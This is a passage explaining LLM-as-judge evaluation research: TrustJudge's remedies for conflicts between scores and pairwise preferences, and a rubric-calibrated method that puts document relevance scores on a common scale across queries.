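Another check is to ask the judge which of two answers is better and compare its choice with the scores it gave them separately. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The judge compared each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and a changed choice counted as a tie.

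A pair of answers counts as a conflict if the judge picks the one with the lower score, picks either one when the scores are equal, or calls a tie when the scores differ. Coarse scales produce many conflicts because they give many answers the same score. In the 100-answer example, the 20 answers that score 7 form 190 pairs, and each pair is a conflict unless the judge calls a tie.

The preferences can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or it may call A equal to B and B equal to C but prefer A to C. The table shows how often each problem occurred with ordinary methods and with the remedies in TrustJudge. The last two columns give the share of five-answer sets with contradictory preferences.

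| Judge | Score conflicts, 5-point scale | Score conflicts, TrustJudge | Contradictory preferences, ordinary method | Contradictory preferences, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The remedy for scores is to use a 100-point scale and take the probability-weighted mean, which the program converts back to the original range. For Llama 3.1 70B, using only the mean reduced conflicts to 17.1%, and using only the finer scale reduced them to 17.9%.

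Part of this reduction comes from breaking ties, since even a random tie-break would resolve half of the conflicts between equal scores and a clear preference. The new scores were also hardly more accurate. On the 5-point scale, GPT-4o's new score was closer than its ordinary score to the human-checked reference in 50.3% of cases. Fewer conflicts therefore mean that the judge's scores and preferences agree more often, but not necessarily that its scores are more accurate.

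For preferences, the program adds up the probabilities from both orders instead of calling every changed choice a tie:

$$m_k = p_k^{(1)} + p_{-k}^{(2)}$$

Here $k$ is 1 if the judge prefers the first answer, −1 if it prefers the second and 0 for a tie. The minus sign accounts for the reversed order. The outcome with the largest total wins. This also raised the share of preferences that matched the reference, from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest judge.

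A conflict between a score and a preference doesn't show which one is wrong. No set of scores can match circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so some conflicts must come from the preferences. But *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys' comparisons recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. On US law exams, however, a judge that compared answers with the rubric in view did about as well as one that graded each answer against it. LLM judges that compare answers can also favor the longer answer or the one in a particular position.

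### Yes/no criteria as a common scale

Head-to-head comparisons can separate answers of similar quality, but they don't show whether the top answer is good, since the best of ten poor answers still ranks first. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses pass/fail criteria to solve this problem for documents found by search engines.

A judge first scores small batches of documents for the same query, and a program combines the score differences into a ranking. The judge then marks each document on five yes/no criteria of increasing strictness. From these verdicts, the researchers estimate how difficult each criterion is. They also estimate how to shift and stretch the scores for each query to put them on one scale:

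$$P(\text{pass criterion } c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_c(\tau_j b_i + a_j - \beta_c)}}$$

Here $b_i$ is document $i$'s score from the comparisons, and $\tau_j$ and $a_j$ stretch and shift the scores for query $j$. Criterion $c$ has the same difficulty $\beta_c$ and discrimination $\gamma_c$ for every query. The table gives each criterion's estimated difficulty and the chance, calculated from the formula, that a document at 0 on the common scale passes it.

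| Criterion | Difficulty | Chance of passing at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is related to the query | −2.57 | 95% |
| The document has specific, useful information | −2.00 | 89% |
| It discusses the particular person, thing or detail in the query | −0.25 | 56% |
| It directly answers the main question | 0.71 | 30% |
| It treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 6% |

For any query, a document that scores 0.71 on this scale has an even chance of directly answering it.

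To test the scale, 46 people graded 2,268 documents without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between each query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 before the conversion to 0.795 after it. The conversion doesn't change the order of documents within a query, so the whole gain comes from making scores comparable across queries.

The criteria alone would also give a common scale, but many documents meet the same number of criteria and would tie. Three other LLM judges compared the full method's top ten documents with the top ten by share of criteria met. Each judge picked the full method's list in at least 80% of the cases where it picked either list.

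Schmidt and colleagues note that the questions for the human graders resembled the five criteria by design, which probably helped the scores match. The questions and the criteria both measure how relevant a document seems, not whether it is correct. The researchers suggest the method could work for chatbot answers, but they tested it only on search results.

A single scale may not be enough to rate an answer to a medical question. A model that represents quality as one number could treat the wrong dose in the medicine reply as a chance error in a good answer. Schmidt and colleagues propose separate scales for qualities such as correctness and safety, each with its own criteria, but they haven't tested them.
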